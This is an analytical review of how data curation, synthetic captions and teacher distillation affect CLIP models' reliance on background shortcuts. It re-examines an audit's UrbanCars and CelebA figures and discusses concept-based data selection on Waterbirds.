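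The new model, or student, learns to reproduce the teachers' similarities between all the pictures and captions in a batch. The loss is a mixture of this objective and CLIP's usual one:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{distill}}$$

When λ is 1, as in most of their small experiments, the student learns only by imitation.

The added captions could weaken a background shortcut, because a caption like "A white bear standing on grass" encourages the model to represent the grass separately from the bear. The teacher models could have the opposite effect, because a student trained to imitate their similarities may also learn their shortcuts.

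Faghri and colleagues tested the additions on sets of about 12 million pictures, training each model from scratch. The table gives ImageNet accuracy.

| Added to the original pairs | Pairs from DataComp-1B | Pairs from DFN-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6% | 49.9% |
| Synthetic captions | 51.9% | 54.9% |
| Teachers | 56.3% | 59.5% |
| Both | 61.6% | 63.0% |

With DFN pairs, the additions raised the score by 13.1 points. Using DFN pairs instead of DataComp pairs raised it by 5.3 points without the additions and by only 1.4 points with both additions. A high score for a DFNDR model is therefore poor evidence that DFN's filter selected better pictures.

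These experiments didn't test backgrounds. In the closest test, chat models built with the CLIP encoders answered POPE's questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The additions raised the score from 81.4 to 83.3 for DFN-2B but barely changed it for DataComp-1B (81.8 without them and 81.7 with them).

### Where the audit's 25 points come from

The average UrbanCars score differs by 25 points between models trained on DFNDR-2B and models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this difference to "curation alone". The table gives their averages for ten of the datasets, with worst-group accuracy for CelebA and UrbanCars.

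| Training data | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-5B | 83.4% | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| MetaCLIP-5.4B | 74.1% | 72.3% | 70.2% |
| DFN-2B | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| LAION-2B | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| DataComp-1B | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | 77.4% | 84.2% | 49.7% |
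| MetaCLIP-400M | 69.1% | 74.7% | 47.5% |

DFN-2B has the same pairs as DFNDR-2B, but its average UrbanCars score is 15.9 points lower, so most of the 25-point difference must come from something other than the choice of pairs. On CelebA, DFNDR-2B and CommonCrawl-2.5B differ by only 0.3 points. Curation doesn't guarantee a good UrbanCars score, since two MetaCLIP datasets are at the bottom of the table.

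For some rows, the averages can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture or training method. Faghri and colleagues made DFNDR-2B to train their MobileCLIP2 models, which average 80.1% on UrbanCars but use a different architecture from most of the others. The MetaCLIP-5.4B row must consist of the five models in the PE family, because its averages exactly match theirs on all three tests.

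The "unfiltered" labels are also doubtful. The audit's ViT-L/14 trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B scored 77.9% on ImageNet. In Gadre and colleagues' experiments, the same backbone scored 72.3% when trained on an unfiltered pool five times as large, and 76.4% when the pool was filtered by similarity. The audit's models are probably the OpenCLIP models of the same sizes, which were trained on 2.5 billion pairs selected from Common Crawl with MetaCLIP's method. If so, the 25-point comparison is between two curated datasets.

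The audit's figures for CommonPool-1B have a similar problem. Gadre and colleagues trained six ViT-B/16 models on data from this pool, one without filtering and five with different filters. The models' ImageNet accuracies were 45.9%, 51.6%, 55.3%, 56.1%, 57.2% and 57.8%. Their mean of 54.0% and standard deviation of 4.5 points exactly match the audit's figures, so five of the six models that the audit treats as unfiltered were almost certainly trained on filtered data.

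CommonPool-1B's tie with DataComp-1B therefore doesn't show that filtering is useless. The CommonPool-1B models also processed only about a tenth as many examples as the standard DataComp-1B models. Similarly, the improvement with larger CommonPool datasets can't be credited to dataset size alone, because between 128 million and a billion pairs the models also changed from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches and trained for ten times as long.

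### The same backbone with different data

A fairer comparison would change only the training data. Sarridis and colleagues compared models within seven groups, where the models in each group share a family, input width and patch size but differ in training data. They plotted the results and concluded that models trained on larger and curated datasets tend to be more robust, but they didn't give an average effect. They also didn't list backbone size or length of training among the matched properties, and both can affect the result.

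Scores elsewhere in the audit allow a rough comparison with the backbone held fixed. The table gives worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

| Training data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 29.6% | 51.2% | not available |
| LAION-400M | 52.0% | 66.4% | not available |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 54.4% | 71.2% | not available |
| LAION-2B | 66.0% | 67.2% | 48.8% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | 69.2% | 70.8% | 26.8% |
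| DataComp-1B | 70.4% | 61.2% | not available |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | not available | not available | 46.1% |
| DFN-5B | not available | not available | 84.8% |

CommonCrawl-2.5B ranks near the top for both smaller backbones. Its low overall average comes from the larger models, particularly ViT-H/14. A dataset's ranking depends so much on the backbone that a single average isn't very informative.

DFN-5B provides the strongest evidence that better data helps, because its ViT-H/14 scored at least 36 points higher than the other three. But this comparison covers only one backbone, and LAION-2B's ViT-H/14 is a weak baseline, since a smaller ViT-L/14 trained on the same data scored higher, at 72.8%.

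Models trained on OpenAI's data and on MetaCLIP-400M differ by 20 to 25 points in worst-group accuracy, even though the datasets are the same size and MetaCLIP's makers designed theirs to resemble OpenAI's. Small differences in how the data was selected might have a large effect, or the six car words used as prompts might suit one set of models better. Worst-group accuracy alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

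The DataComp figure for ViT-B/16 is probably too low for the full dataset. Its ImageNet accuracy in the audit is 68.3%, halfway between 73.5% for a model trained on all of DataComp-1B and 63.1% for one trained on a 140-million-pair subset. Sarridis and colleagues seem to have averaged the two. Averaging would also explain why DataComp was the only dataset in their patch-size comparison whose ImageNet accuracy rose with larger patches.

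### Selecting pictures by the concepts in them

Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tail*, tried a kind of selection that takes account of what the dataset already contains. A sparse autoencoder listed the visual concepts in each picture, such as a beak, a branch or a person's hand. They then built a subset one picture at a time, aiming for the highest value of

$$F(S) = \sum_{c}\log\left(1+\sum_{i\in S} x_{ic}\right)$$

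where S is the subset and x with subscripts i and c is the strength of concept c in picture i. The logarithm makes each further example of a concept worth less. Suppose the subset has 99 pictures with snow and one with grass, and every strength is 1. Another picture with snow adds ln(101/100), about 0.01, while another with grass adds ln(3/2), about 0.41.

The method also gave credit for concepts that appear in similar pictures, to avoid filling the subset with one-off oddities. On a bird-identification dataset, selecting 10% of the pictures purely for rare concepts gave 33.1% accuracy, compared with 42.9% for the full method.

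The formula scores each concept separately, so a picture of a polar bear on grass scores low if the subset already has many pictures of polar bears and many of grass, even if the two never appear together. On Waterbirds, however, the method selected many more of the unusual combinations. The table compares subsets containing 10% of the training pictures. The last column shows the share of birds that the model classified correctly on all four replacement backgrounds.

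| Selection | Pictures that break the usual pairing | Worst-group accuracy | Correct on all four backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| By concepts | 18.8% | 68.6% | 86.5% |
| Random, same group sizes | 18.8% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Difficult pictures, same group sizes | 18.8% | 52.2% | 73.7% |
| Easy pictures, same group sizes | 18.8% | 64.0% | 85.8% |

Selecting training images by concept raised worst-group accuracy by 16.3 points. A random selection with the same group sizes raised it by 11.4 points, and the other 4.9 may come from choosing better pictures within each group. On the replacement backgrounds, matching the group sizes produced 26.6 of the 28.9 points gained. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from including more birds on the wrong background.

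The remaining 4.9 points are uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues changed how many similar pictures the method uses, its worst-group accuracy varied from 62.8% to 71.5%. Group sizes aren't all that matters, though, because difficult pictures in the same proportions did no better than a random selection.

Selecting by concepts also didn't beat using all the data. Worst-group accuracy was 80.1% after training on the full Waterbirds training set and 79.3% after training on the half selected by concepts. The method is a way to keep useful rare pictures when discarding data. Web filters also discard data, on a much larger scale.

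The Waterbirds models were ResNet-50 classifiers trained on labeled images. Zhang and colleagues tested contrastive pretraining separately by training CLIP ViT-B/16 models from scratch on subsets of a dataset of 12 million captioned images. When they kept half the pairs, selecting by concepts gave 25.9% ImageNet accuracy, compared with 23.9% for selecting by CLIP score and 20.9% for random selection. They tested these CLIP models only on ImageNet and on matching images with captions, so the effect on background shortcuts is unknown.

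### Training from scratch on altered data

The best way to isolate the effect of curation is to train models from scratch and change one property of the data. Several of the experiments above do this, but they don't measure background shortcuts. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues changed the captions while keeping the pictures, and Faghri and colleagues added synthetic captions, but neither changed how often objects appear on particular backgrounds. Wang and colleagues controlled that pairing in ColoredCOCO, but they fine-tuned CLIP models already trained on web data.

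The six CommonPool-1B models come closest to a test of filtering because they share a pool, a backbone and a length of training. Sarridis and colleagues tested all six on UrbanCars, but the paper gives only their average worst-group accuracy (62.0%) and the standard deviation (7.7 points). Separate scores for each filter would show whether any of them helped, although with one training run each, small differences could be due to chance.

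A more direct experiment could use Gadre and colleagues' standard training recipe. Researchers would train models on datasets with the same number of polar bear pictures but a rising share on grass, such as 10%, 25% and 50%, with similar changes for other animals. Testing the models on CounterAnimal would measure how much the new pairings help. To test Xue and colleagues' prediction about captions, researchers could train a second set of models on the original pictures with captions that describe each animal in more detail.

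The smallest version of the recipe takes about four hours on one processor, but its models reach at most about 5% accuracy on ImageNet, too low for a useful test. The version with 1.28 billion training examples reaches 63% with the best of Gadre and colleagues' filters. The changes in pairing would also have to be large, judging by the worked example based on Wang and colleagues' theory.
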